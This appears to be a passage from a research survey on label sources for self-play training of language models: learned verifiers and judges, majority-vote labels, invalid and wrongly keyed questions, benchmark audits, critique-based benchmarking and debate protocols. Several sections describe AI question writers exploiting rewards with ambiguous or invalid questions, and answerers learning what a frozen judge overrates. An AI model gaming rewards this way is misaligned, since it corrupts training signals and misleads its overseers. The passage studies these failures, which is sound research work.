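To counter this, Yang and colleagues train the verifier only on cases that a fixed rule can mark, and only when the verifier's majority verdict agrees with the text match. Removing this safeguard lowered the average from 47.2 to 45.7, which they attribute to the verifier learning from its own mistaken votes. With a verifier they never trained, the average was 46.8, so training with the safeguard added only 0.4 points and training without it was worse than no training. The differences are small and come from one model, but they suggest that most of the verifier's value came from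 its existing ability to compare answers.

The safeguard is also better at preventing a verifier from accepting everything than at correcting one that already does. The filter would discard the cases where the text match disagreed with such a verifier, leaving only cases where accepting was right and no examples that taught it to reject. For free-text answers, the text match is often wrong, so the filter would throw out correct paraphrases that the verifier had accepted and keep those that it had wrongly rejected. The filter should work best for multiple-choice and numerical questions, where matching the text is a good guide to correctness.

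### A model that scores answers without a reference

Open-ended requests have no reference answer, so *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that gives each response a score between 0 and 1. The answerer's reward rises with the score, while the question writer's falls. The system writes all its own questions, but it starts with outside judgement because its judge is initially Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing model that its developers had trained on comparisons between responses.

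If the judge never changes, the answerer may eventually produce responses that the judge can't tell apart, leaving nothing to learn from the scores. Chu and colleagues therefore train the judge in every round too. Training it on its own rankings could reinforce its biases, so they train it on pairs of responses where how the system produced them is supposed to determine which is better.

In role pairs, the answerer and the question writer both respond to a question. The answerer's response counts as the better one, because training has rewarded the answerer for good responses and the question writer only for difficult questions. In decomposition pairs, the question writer splits a task into parts, the answerer completes each part, and the question writer combines the results. The combined response counts as better than the answerer's attempt at the whole task, on the assumption that the parts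 are easier to get right.

The judge learns from both kinds through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into preferences:

probability that A is better than B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

These scores are the judge's raw outputs, before the system converts them to a range of 0 to 1. The supposedly better response has a 0.73 probability of being better if it scores one point higher than the other response, and a 0.27 probability if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the judge to raise this probability.

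The order is less certain than the design assumes. Chu and colleagues showed the pairs to Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model, in both possible orders and left out ties. It agreed with the expected order for 87.9% of the role pairs in the first round, but later for only about 66%. They attribute the fall to harder questions, on which both models struggle. For decomposition pairs, splitting up the task helps an answerer little if it can't yet handle the parts. Agreement on these pairs was only 21.1% in the first round and stayed below half until the fourth, then reached roughly 70–80%.

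If Claude's verdicts are right, most of the decomposition pairs in the first round trained the judge toward the wrong preference. The system builds both kinds of pair from the same held-out questions. If it builds equal numbers of each, only about 54.5% of the first round's labels agreed with Claude, little better than chance. The judge trains on both kinds at once, so the bad pairs can cancel out much of what it learns from the good ones. This weakens Chu and colleagues' point that the judge always has a usable signal because one kind is reliable early and the other late. An obvious experiment would be to hold back the decomposition pairs until the fourth round.

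To test whether updating the judge mattered, Chu and colleagues ran the system with a frozen judge, using Qwen3-4B-Base for the other two roles. This version kept pace with the full system for about three rounds and then levelled off, while the full system improved through the tenth.

| Version | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
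| Updated judge | 54.38 | 20.81 |

Training with the frozen judge produced about 82% of the full gain on checkable tests and 60% on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues conclude that the answerer plateaued because it had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. The plateau could also have occurred because the answerer learned to produce whatever the frozen judge overrates, which is harder to do when the judge changes every round. The open-ended tests also rely on automated judges, so part of the gain on them may reflect preferences that the judges share. The checkable tests are less exposed to this problem, and updating the judge helped less on them.

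### The sources compared

Broader coverage generally comes with a weaker guarantee. The cost column leaves out the answerer's ordinary attempts, which every game needs anyway.

| Source of the answer or mark | Coverage | Extra cost | Guarantee | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Tasks that fit in a program | A few program runs | The program gives this output, or this input satisfies it | The wording asks for something else |
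| Hidden document | Factual questions with a written source | Searches, an extra attempt at each question, and discarded questions | A model reached the answer from the source at least once | Another correct answer that the source doesn't mention |
| Majority vote | Questions with short answers that a program can match | Almost none | This is the model's most common answer | A mistake that most attempts share |
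| Judge with a reference answer | Free-text answers | Several short verdicts on each attempt | The judge considers the response equivalent to the reference answer | A wrong reference answer, or a judge trained on its own mistakes |
| Judge without a reference answer | Almost any request | A score for every response, plus any training of the judge | The judge rates the response highly | A response that suits the judge without being better |

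## Ambiguous, invalid and wrongly keyed questions

A reference answer from any source can be wrong, and some questions have no right answer. The table gives one example of each common defect.

| Defect | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | "A baker sells half of her rolls on Monday and a third of the remainder on Tuesday. How many are left?" | The question never says how many rolls she had |
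| Contradiction | "A triangle has sides of 3, 4 and 8 cm. What is its area?" | No such triangle exists, because 3 + 4 is less than 8 |
| Two readings | "How many whole numbers are there between 10 and 20?" | The answer is 9 without the endpoints and 11 with them |
| Several correct answers | "Name a prime number between 20 and 30." Reference answer: 23 | 29 is also correct, but gets no credit |
| Wrong reference answer | "How many days were there in 1900?" Reference answer: 366 | 1900 was not a leap year, so the answer is 365 |
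| Correct answer rejected | "What is 3 divided by 4?" Reference answer: 0.75 | The marking program compares characters and rejects "3/4" |

A missing condition, a contradiction or a double meaning is a fault in the wording, so somebody has to rewrite or discard the question. The other defects are easier to fix. The question about primes becomes valid once the marking rule accepts both 23 and 29, and the questions about 1900 and three quarters only need better marking.

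The solve rate doesn't show which defect caused a failure, but the spread of answers gives some clues. If eight attempts all give 365 and the reference answer is 366, the reference answer is suspect. Two large clusters of answers suggest that the question can be read in two ways. Neither sign is conclusive, because the attempts may share a misconception.

### Stronger answerers leave a dirtier set

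Suppose that a share b of the questions is broken and that the answerer always fails these. It also fails a share f of the valid questions. The broken share of its failures is then:

broken share of failures = b / (b + (1 − b) × f)

If 50 of 1,000 questions are broken, an answerer that fails 10% of the valid questions fails 95 of them and all 50 broken ones, so broken questions make up 34% of its failures. On the same set, a stronger answerer that fails only 2% of the valid questions fails 19 of them and all 50 broken ones, which raises the broken share to 72%. The share rises because the stronger answerer fails fewer valid questions.

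This could explain the pattern in Adversarial NLI, where human checkers confirmed a smaller share of the apparent failures once the writers faced a stronger model. It is a serious problem for anyone who builds a test set from the questions a model failed, because the set looks harder with each new model, but a growing share of that difficulty comes from faulty questions.

A filter that catches 80% of the broken questions leaves ten of the 50. Broken questions then make up about 10% of the weaker answerer's failures and 34% of the stronger one's. The weaker answerer has the same 34% share without the filter, because the filter cuts the broken questions by a factor of five and the stronger answerer fails one-fifth as many valid questions. If failures on valid questions fell by another factor of five, the filter would have to catch 96% of the broken questions to keep the share at 34%.

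The formula's assumption that the answerer fails every broken question is pessimistic. If the answerer fails only half of them, as it might when each has two equally likely readings, the broken share for the stronger answerer without a filter falls from 72% to 57%. However, the assumption that the filter never rejects a valid question is optimistic, because a model that checks validity may well mistake a very hard question for a faulty one. If the filter also rejected half of the 19 valid questions that the stronger answerer failed, the broken share after filtering would rise from 34% to 51%.

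Broken questions also make the differences between models look smaller. On the unfiltered set, the two answerers have apparent error rates of 14.5% and 6.9%, a ratio of about two to one, but the weaker model makes five times as many real mistakes. Broken questions are concentrated among those where an answer was marked wrong, so it makes sense to check those first, as MathDuels does. However, this approach misses a broken question if every answerer happens to give the expected answer.

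### An even split earns the most

Keeping the questions that the answerer fails selects for faulty questions, even when the question writer is untrained. Training can add to this effect if the writer learns which faults earn a reward. R-Zero's reward is highest when half of the answerer's attempts agree with the most common answer, so a writer can earn it with ambiguous questions that split the answers.

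Suppose a question has two equally likely readings and the answerer makes no mistakes under either. If its ten answers split five to five, the question earns the maximum reward of 1, but the split is usually less even, so the average reward is about 0.75. That is nearly four times the 0.2 for a valid question that gets the same correct answer in nine attempts out of ten.

R-Zero's filter, which requires three to seven matching attempts out of ten, also passes the ambiguous question more often than the valid one, about 89% of the time compared with about 7%. The valid question usually fails because more than seven of the answerer's attempts match.

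A valid question that the answerer solves half the time would receive the same reward as the ambiguous one, but leaving out a few words may be easier than finding a problem of exactly the right difficulty. Valid questions also become easier as the answerer learns. The split caused by ambiguity may last longer, because chance decides which reading wins an evenly divided vote. Over many similar questions, the labels would match each reading about equally often, so the updates would tend to cancel out.

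Huang and colleagues describe the filter as an "implicit quality control mechanism", arguing that very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or its label unreliable. This is reasonable for questions whose answers vary widely. But the filter also removes questions with very high agreement, many of which are valid but easy for the answerer. The remaining questions may be better or worse than the original pool, depending on whether the filter removes more flawed questions or more valid ones.

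### How many of R-Zero's questions were valid?

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang (also R-Zero's first author) and colleagues (2026) measured how the share of valid questions changed over five rounds of R-Zero. They ran it on Qwen3-4B-Base, drew 200 questions at random from each round's pool, and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judge whether each was valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Each figure has a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points, so chance can't explain the fall.

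Only 27.64% of the fifth-round questions that passed the consistency filter were valid, compared with 39.5% before filtering, so invalid questions passed about 1.7 times as often as valid ones. This run used a slightly looser filter than the published one, with an upper limit of 80% agreement. The 27.64% figure matches 34 valid questions out of 123, which suggests that 123 of the 200 sampled questions passed. If so, the filter let through 74% of the invalid questions and 43% of the valid ones.

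The filter can still be useful for training. When Huang and colleagues removed it, their average score fell from 49.07 to 47.35 in mathematics and from 31.15 to 26.69 in general reasoning. Dropping questions that the answerer always gets right can help even if the remaining set contains more faults. Doing this would make no sense for a test set, because valid easy questions do little harm there, while invalid ones give misleading results.

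Li and colleagues also classified 1,317 invalid questions from the filtered training sets of the five rounds.

| Type of fault | Share |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | 28.9% |
| No solution | 27.5% |
| Ambiguity | 23.9% |
| Missing information | 13.7% |
| Poorly formed | 5.5% |
| Other | 0.5% |

The even split between two readings is therefore only part of the explanation. More than half of these questions contained a contradiction or had no solution, yet the answerer's attempts had agreed often enough to pass the filter. It must usually have given a definite answer where none existed, perhaps by ignoring one of the conditions. Another test by Li and colleagues supports this. They gave R-Zero's answerers a set of questions that included 176 invalid ones and told them to reject any faulty question. Over ten rounds of training, the answerers rejected between about 10% and 26% of the invalid questions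 in each round.

### Who checked the checker?

All of these validity rates depend on GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and colleagues also built a separate set of 2,240 labelled questions to teach an answerer to reject faulty ones, and people reviewed the cases in that set that the model had flagged for human attention. Li and colleagues describe no such review for the 200-question samples used to measure the fall from 76.5% to 39.5%.

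The model's judgements could exaggerate the fall. The instructions for labelling the 2,240 questions include a category for those the model cannot judge reliably, which Li and colleagues count as invalid. If they judged the samples in the same way, a valid question that was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol to assess would have counted as a fault. Such cases could become more common as the questions get harder. If mathematicians reviewed a few hundred questions, including some that the model had accepted, the results would show how much this matters.

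Li and colleagues' modified system, R-Quest, discourages invalid questions, and the same judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 94.5–97.5% of its questions valid in rounds four to ten. This is some evidence that the judge wasn't simply stricter with later questions. But R-Quest's answerer had learned what counts as valid from GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, so the system's question writer may partly have learned to satisfy that judge.

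Even if the fall is real, it doesn't prove that the question writer learned to exploit the reward. Hard questions may simply be difficult to write correctly. *D²Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) prompted a base model to write problems modelled on reference questions. The share that GPT-5.2 accepted as usable fell as the reference questions got harder. The base model hadn't been trained on a difficulty reward, so exploitation can't explain that result. Both causes may operate in R-Zero. Researchers could separate them by comparing trained and untrained question writers at the same level of difficulty.

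*RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about images using a consistency reward with the same shape as R-Zero's, and its results point in the same direction. Without a check on quality, the share of questions that were valid and had a correct label fell below 10% late in training. Many of the bad questions looked difficult only because they had little to do with the image or the image didn't contain the answer. This measure is stricter than Li and colleagues' because it requires a correct label as well as a valid question, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

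### Wrong labels on valid questions

R-Zero's majority-vote labels can be wrong even when the question is sound. Huang and colleagues measured the labels' accuracy twice for the four-billion-parameter model. In one test, they treated GPT-4o's answers to 200 questions from each of the first three rounds as correct. In the other, they used answers from Google's Gemini. The last column shows a version in which one model both writes and answers the questions. Each round trains the answerer for 15 steps.

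| Step | GPT-4o as reference | Gemini as reference | Gemini, one model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 63.4% |
| 30 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 46.6% |
| 45 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 32.6% |
| 60 | Not reported | 42.2% | 33.8% |

Label accuracy declines steeply against both references, but the two estimates differ by 8 points at step 15 and by more than 14 at step 45. The samples also differed, so the gap doesn't come only from the two models. Even so, 63% is not a reliable estimate of how many labels were right. Using GPT-4o as the reference may also overstate accuracy, because a label counts as accurate if GPT-4o happens to match the vote on a question that has no correct answer.

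Invalid questions complicate another of Huang and colleagues' findings. They tested the answerer from step 15 on the questions from each round. Its agreement with GPT-4o fell from 59% on the first set to 47% on the third, which they take as confirmation that the questions were getting harder. A rising share of invalid questions would also lower agreement, because two models are less likely to agree on a question with no right answer. The questions probably did get harder, but this test can't show by how much.

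Model size had little effect on how often Gemini agreed with the labels. At step 15, Gemini agreed with 70.6% of them for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 71.0% for a four-billion-parameter one. By step 60, the figures had fallen to 44.0% and 42.2%. This makes sense if each question writer targets questions on which its own answerer is unsure. A better answerer then receives harder questions, so its votes are no more reliable.

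*AERO* (2026) reports a similar decline for another self-play system. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of majority-vote labels had fallen to 35.06% by the fifth round. *AERO* attributes this to the questions getting harder, and describes majority voting as increasingly prone to "collective hallucinations".

Li and colleagues separated invalid questions from wrong labels by checking labels only on questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had judged valid. In R-Zero's tenth round, 49.0% of the questions were valid, somewhat more than in the fifth, but only 2.06% of those valid questions had correct labels. Missing answers and unclear verdicts were not counted as correct, so some of the remaining labels may not have been definitely wrong. Still, hardly any questions in that round were both valid and correctly labeled, and a validity check alone would not have revealed this.

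### Does repairing the questions help?

To test whether invalid questions harm training, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The original version had 766 valid questions and 507 invalid ones, about 40% of the set. The second version kept the valid questions and replaced the invalid ones with repaired versions by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was instructed to keep the subject and change the difficulty as little as possible.

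The two models performed similarly early in training and then diverged. By the end of training, the model trained on the original questions averaged 46.54 over seven mathematics benchmarks, and the model trained on the repaired questions averaged 49.91. The untrained model averaged 46.17, so training on the original questions had barely improved its score.

This is the best evidence that the faults themselves do damage, because most of the data was identical. It doesn't show how much of the 3.37-point difference comes from removing bad questions and how much from adding 507 good ones. Training a third model on only the 766 valid questions would separate these effects. GPT-5.6 Sol is also much stronger than the model that wrote the questions, so its repairs may have improved more than their validity. The experiment covers one small model, and its training set had a smaller share of invalid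 questions than R-Zero's fifth round, where about 72% of the questions that passed the filter were invalid.

The image study is weaker support because it changed several things at once. In its quality check, the current answerer judges both the question and the voted label. The result affects the question writer's reward and determines which questions reach the answerer. When the two roles took turns every five updates, the average score after 60 steps was 51.71 with this check and 44.85 without it, compared with 48.17 for the untrained model.

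With longer turns of 20 updates, the difference was much smaller (50.80 against 49.96). Shorter turns give the question writer more up-to-date feedback on what confuses the answerer. That seems to speed up learning when the questions are checked, and the damage when they aren't.

Label errors don't fully explain when training starts to fail. Huang and colleagues found that the 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline while 70.6% of its labels were still accurate, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until its label accuracy had fallen to 48.8%. They conclude that there is no single accuracy threshold and that other causes, such as a loss of variety in the questions, probably contribute.

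### The same faults in tests that people write

Questions written by people can have these problems too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. A model must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing those with faults.

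OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, published in February, of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required one particular implementation. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the hidden tests came from a code change that had fixed three, so models often made the requested repair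 correctly and still failed.

OpenAI chose the problems it audited based on a model's failures, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty problems, so the fault rate for the full 500 is at least 16.4%; the other 362 were not audited. If those 82 were the only faulty ones, o3 had trouble with 56 of the 418 sound problems, or 13.4%. With b = 16.4% and f = 13.4%, the selection formula gives 59.4%, so a fault rate of about one in six is enough to make most of the failures suspect.

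If no model could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so the leading models were already close to that limit. But some models do pass faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, it mentioned in its reasoning a parameter that the task description didn't require, and linked it to a particular release of the software. The model had probably seen the project's release notes in training, so success on a problem like this may show only that a model remembers the original fix.

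OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

Humanity's Last Exam is closer to a question-and-answer game, because its makers accepted only questions that leading models had failed. In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions. The audit covered the 321 questions in those subjects that had no images, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). An AI research agent and independent experts compared the official answers with published papers. The papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

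This sample was chosen by subject and format, so the 30% is an estimate for a whole section of the benchmark, unlike OpenAI's 59.4%. But the models had already screened the submissions, and only questions they failed got through. Suppose they failed 30% of the valid submissions and all of the wrongly keyed ones. An error rate of only 11% among the submissions would then produce 30% among the questions that got through.

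The human checks were not thorough enough to correct this. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. The benchmark's developers later did their own check and found a lower error rate, about 18%. Neither figure is exact, because experts can disagree about what the literature supports.

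In R-Zero's first round, 23.5% of the questions were invalid, which is within the range that the audits found in tests written by experts. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ and R-Zero's figure doesn't include wrong labels. The people who wrote for Humanity's Last Exam also had a reason to prefer questions that models failed, and they produced many faulty ones without repeated training on that reward. R-Zero's question writer did have that training, and by the fifth round 60.5% of its questions were invalid.

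## Accepting answers that survive criticism

Correcting a wrong reference answer normally requires someone who can work out the right one. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Critique-Resilient Benchmarking for questions that are too hard for that. Under this method, an answer counts as correct if no critic finds an error in it that a verifier with limited time can confirm. People judge one claim at a time, such as whether a particular counterexample refutes a particular step, so they don't have to solve the problem or read the whole solution.

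Finding an error in an answer can take much less work than certifying that the answer is correct, and the method relies on this difference. Someone certifying a 50-page proof has to check every line, but one wrong line is enough to invalidate it. Marro and colleagues call the evidence of an error a witness. Their method suits fields where wrong answers usually have a witness that someone can check from a short excerpt, as in much of mathematics and programming.

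A critic can make three kinds of claim.

| Critique | What the critic must show | Result if upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | A specific error, such as a counterexample or an invalid step | The answerer loses |
| Ill-posedness | A defect in the question, such as two readings with different answers | The question is dropped |
| Obscurity | A specific gap that prevents the verifier from checking the answer in the time available | The answerer loses |

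For the baker's question with the missing words, the witness of ill-posedness would be the two readings and their answers, 20 and 10.

The verifier can uphold a claim, reject it or leave it unresolved. Marro and colleagues require it to be sound, meaning that it never upholds a false claim. If a sound verifier upholds a claim that an answer is incorrect, this proves the answer wrong. If it has upheld no such claim, we know only that the answer has survived so far.

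### One question through both stages

One question GPT-3.5 wrote for the experiment was to find "the radical of the ideal" generated by x² − 4, among polynomials with whole-number coefficients. This means finding every such polynomial with a power that is a multiple of x² − 4. The only ones are the multiples of x² − 4 themselves.

In the first stage, GPT-3.5 must submit its own answer, and the other models can attack both the answer and the question. Suppose it claims that x − 2 also qualifies. A critic can refute this by setting x = −2, which makes x² − 4 and therefore all its multiples zero. But x − 2 is then −4, and no power of −4 is zero. A verifier can confirm this in a minute without knowing how to find a radical. The question is then discarded, and GPT-3.5 can try again, with up to five attempts per topic.

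If GPT-3.5's answer survives, the other seven models attempt the question in the second stage. A model that gives up loses. If it answers, GPT-3.5 either accepts the answer, in which case the model wins, or claims an error. The two models can debate the claim for up to five turns each, and the remaining six then judge it. A unanimous verdict stands. If the judges disagree, the claim goes to a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, who may use any tool, including a language model.

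Marro and colleagues include one example in which the judges disagreed. The answerer had confused the Hilbert–Schmidt norm with the trace norm, two measures of an operator's size, and admitted the mistake in the debate. Five of the six judges upheld the critique. GPT-3.5 voted for the answerer, although it described the critique as valid in its explanation.

A critique that mixes real and imaginary errors succeeds if at least one important error is real. But if the answer is wrong only for a reason the critic didn't name, the judges must reject the critique and the answerer wins. An answer can therefore count as a success even when the judges know it is wrong. Episodes that have missing data or that the human adjudicators can't resolve don't count for either side.

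### Rating writers and answerers

The remaining wins and losses go into a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which J-Zero used to train its judge:

probability that the answerer wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here β is the answerer's strength, α is the question writer's strength, and δ is how much harder this question is than the writer's typical one. If β exceeds α by 1, a question with δ = 1 cancels that advantage and leaves the answerer with a 50% chance.

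The writer's strength covers both setting hard questions and spotting errors in the replies. Marro and colleagues considered rating these skills separately, but they can't be separated using the outcomes, because a reply may survive criticism if the question was easy or if the writer missed a mistake.

The formula also has no term for whether a question is valid, so ill-posed questions have to be left out. If every answerer lost on an unanswerable question, the formula would treat it as a very hard one, raising the writer's rating and lowering the answerers' ratings.

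Leaving invalid questions out of the writer rating removes the reward for writing them but doesn't penalise the writer. GPT-3.5 produced a valid question on only eight of 44 topics, and its rating depends only on those eight. The rating is therefore incomplete without the share of questions that survived criticism, which Marro and colleagues report separately.

### Results for eight models

The experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale. Each model had to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and 271 of the 352 questions survived the first stage. The four strongest models, listed last above, succeeded on every topic within their five attempts, while GPT-4o succeeded on 37, Llama on 35 and Phi-4 on 15.

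Seven answerers attempted each surviving question, giving 1,897 scored episodes. Answerers won 1,226 (65%) and gave no answer in 78. The question writers accepted 1,201 of the other 1,819 replies and attacked 618. About 44 of those attacks (7%) went to people for a ruling (the published counts are off by two). People also ruled on 17 claims about questions or reference answers, and on 125 claims from preliminary experiments and earlier attempts to write valid questions. These rulings took about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per claim if that figure covers all 186.

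To test stability, Marro and colleagues fitted the ratings on some questions and predicted the outcomes on others. The predictions were right 92.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always predicting that the answerer wins. GPT-5.4, a stronger model used as a stand-in for the truth, judged 97–99% of the four strongest models' answers correct, but only 16–45% of the four weaker models' answers. If those judgements match the outcomes of the game, predicting that the four strong models win and the four weak ones lose would be right about 82% of the time, so the obvious gap between the two groups would account for most of the improvement over the baseline.

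The answerer ratings also correlated with scores on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.85 for AIME 2025, 0.83 for BRUMO 2025 and 0.82 for HMMT February 2025. But on AIME, for example, the four strong models scored at least 89% and the others at most 20%. A ranking that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each at random would have an average correlation of 0.76, so the results are weak evidence that the method can rank models of similar ability.

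The questions also seem to have been too easy for the leading models, which is a problem for a method meant to replace saturated benchmarks. If the top four models answer 97–99% of the questions correctly, few failures remain to distinguish them.

### Can a weak judge do the job?

Marro and colleagues also wanted to know whether people could still judge claims about models much more capable than themselves. As a proxy, they had each of the eight models, including GPT-3.5, replace the human adjudicators. The ranking of answerers stayed the same or two neighbours swapped places. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), the project page for the ICML conference version, they infer that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

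The test doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The substitute judge replaced only the human verdicts, which covered about 44 disputed replies and 17 claims about questions or reference answers. Unanimous panels, which usually included several of the strong models, had already settled most of the other disputes. The judges also saw the debate and were told to treat a concession as proof that the critic was right, so in an episode like the one about the two norms, a judge could reach the right verdict without understanding the mathematics.

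A second result seems to offer better support. GPT-5.4 agreed with GPT-3.5 on 95.3% of critiques but judged only 15.7% of GPT-3.5's own answers correct. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

But they also report an F1 score of 0.976 for GPT-3.5's critiques. F1 measures accuracy but gives no credit when both models return a negative verdict. If that never happened, 95.3% agreement would give an F1 of 2 × 0.953 / 1.953, which is 0.976. The other seven models' scores fit the same formula to within about 0.001. The verdicts the models agreed on must therefore have been almost all the same, and a judge that always gave that verdict would have done about as well. This makes the result weak evidence that GPT-3.5 can tell a good critique from a bad one.

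### How often is a surviving answer right?

The value of surviving depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Suppose that a share c of the answers is right, that all of these survive, and that critics miss the errors in a share m of the wrong ones. Then:

share of surviving answers that are right = c / (c + (1 − c) × m)

If critics miss 10% of the wrong answers and 97% of all answers are right, then 99.7% of the surviving answers are right. If only 10% of all answers are right, the figure falls to 53%. The method is therefore least reliable on the very hard questions it was designed for.

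Marro and colleagues estimated how many errors survived criticism by checking whether surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other. GPT-5.4 found a contradiction in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. Answers from GPT-3.5 conflicted with those from the four strongest models in nine of 62 pairs, while answers from the four strongest conflicted with each other in only three of 1,570. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors will survive as models improve. Another possible explanation is that strong models make few errors for critics to miss. The check also can't detect a mistake that both answers share.

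In the second stage, only the model that wrote the question criticizes the reply. The 1,201 accepted replies, 63% of all scored episodes, each counted as correct because one model raised no objection. Having all the other models criticize each reply would be a stricter test.

Adding more critics wouldn't catch a mistake that they all make. If the question writer and the judges all rounded 3.69 down to 3, as Chen and colleagues' answerer did, the wrong reference answer would pass the first stage. The writer could then attack a correct reply, and the judges would uphold the attack unanimously, so no person would see the dispute. Having people check a random sample of unanimous verdicts and accepted replies would show how often this happens.

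Marro and colleagues acknowledge that stronger critics may later refute an answer that survives current ones. They regard this as an advantage, because anyone can run stronger critics on the same questions and update the ratings. They also argue that ordinary benchmarks already rely on imperfect measures, whereas their benchmark makes the possible failure explicit. These are good reasons to treat the scores as provisional, but they don't help someone who needs to know now whether the strongest available model is right, since no stronger critic exists yet.

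Marro and colleagues say that the method may not extend to policy analysis, ethics or creative writing. A policy analysis, for example, can be poor because it gives too much weight to a minor concern, and no short excerpt can prove that. Even in mathematics, a wrong answer can be so hard to follow that nobody finds the error. The obscurity rule deals with some of these cases by making the answerer lose if its reasoning can't be checked. But a correct answer with too few steps can also lose under this rule, so the score partly measures how clearly a model writes.

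### What the theory of debate guarantees

The method has a theoretical precedent in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023). They consider a long computation in which some steps depend on human judgement. One AI system writes out all the steps, its opponent points to one that it believes is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. An honest opponent can win by pointing to a mistake if there is one, and an accusation against a correct step fails when the verifier checks it. The number of human judgements therefore stays the same however long the computation is.

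The protocol is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of the honest debater as well as the verifier's. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T × log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This version lets the verifier question separate copies of each debater. In another version, the first debater states where the computation stood at its midpoint, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on that half until one step is left, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps.

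Human judgements also vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a version in which the first system predicts the probability of each judgement. If the opponent objects to a prediction, the verifier samples human judgements to check it. The number of samples doesn't grow with the length of the computation as long as small changes in the judgements have a limited effect on the result. But the constants in the published protocol still require about 20 million samples when a change in the judgements can shift the probability of the final result by no more than the same amount.

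The guarantee depends on conditions that the benchmark doesn't meet. The honest debater must be able to follow every step and predict human judgements accurately, but in the benchmark GPT-3.5 may have to find the flaw in GPT-5.2's reply. The theorems also cover only reasoning that people could check in full with enough time, which includes a proof that is too long to read but not one whose steps nobody understands. The paper that proves them leaves open what happens when the human judge is wrong about some steps.

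If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the dishonest one can quickly produce an argument that would take the honest one exponentially long to refute. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) discusses this "obfuscated arguments problem" and studies protocols with a single AI prover instead. The theorems support checking one disputed step, but they don't show that an answer is right just because these particular models failed to refute it.

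### A comparison with unsolved questions

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected 500 questions with no known answer from about three million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Models called validators screen the answers, and people then check those that pass. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, by contrast, people see only disputed claims, and an accepted answer counts as a win without further checks.

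A validator judges the whole answer instead of one alleged error. In the main version, it first infers a question from the answer and compares that question with the original. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each check runs three times, and the answer must pass every time.

Nie and colleagues tested validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with the official answers hidden. The most precise version needed approval from both Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Only 40% of the answers it accepted were correct, and it accepted only 24.6% of the correct ones. These percentages correspond to 40 accepted answers, of which 16 were correct, out of 65 correct answers in the whole set. Its overall accuracy was 85.4%, but rejecting every answer would have scored 87%. (The official answers contain errors too, so none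 of these figures is exact.)

Adding more checks didn't reliably help. When o3 ran each check five times instead of three, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 31% to 26%, and the validator also accepted fewer of the correct answers.

At least one model's answer passed the validator on 144 of the unsolved questions. People checked 91 of these and found ten correct solutions. The true rate may be higher than 11%, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. A common error was citing references that don't exist. Anyone can catch this by looking up the reference, but the validators weren't built to search the web. A critic needs the means to find an error as well as a verifier who can confirm it. The leaderboard on UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page lists 88 passes and no verified solutions for GPT-5, possibly because nobody has checked those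 answers.

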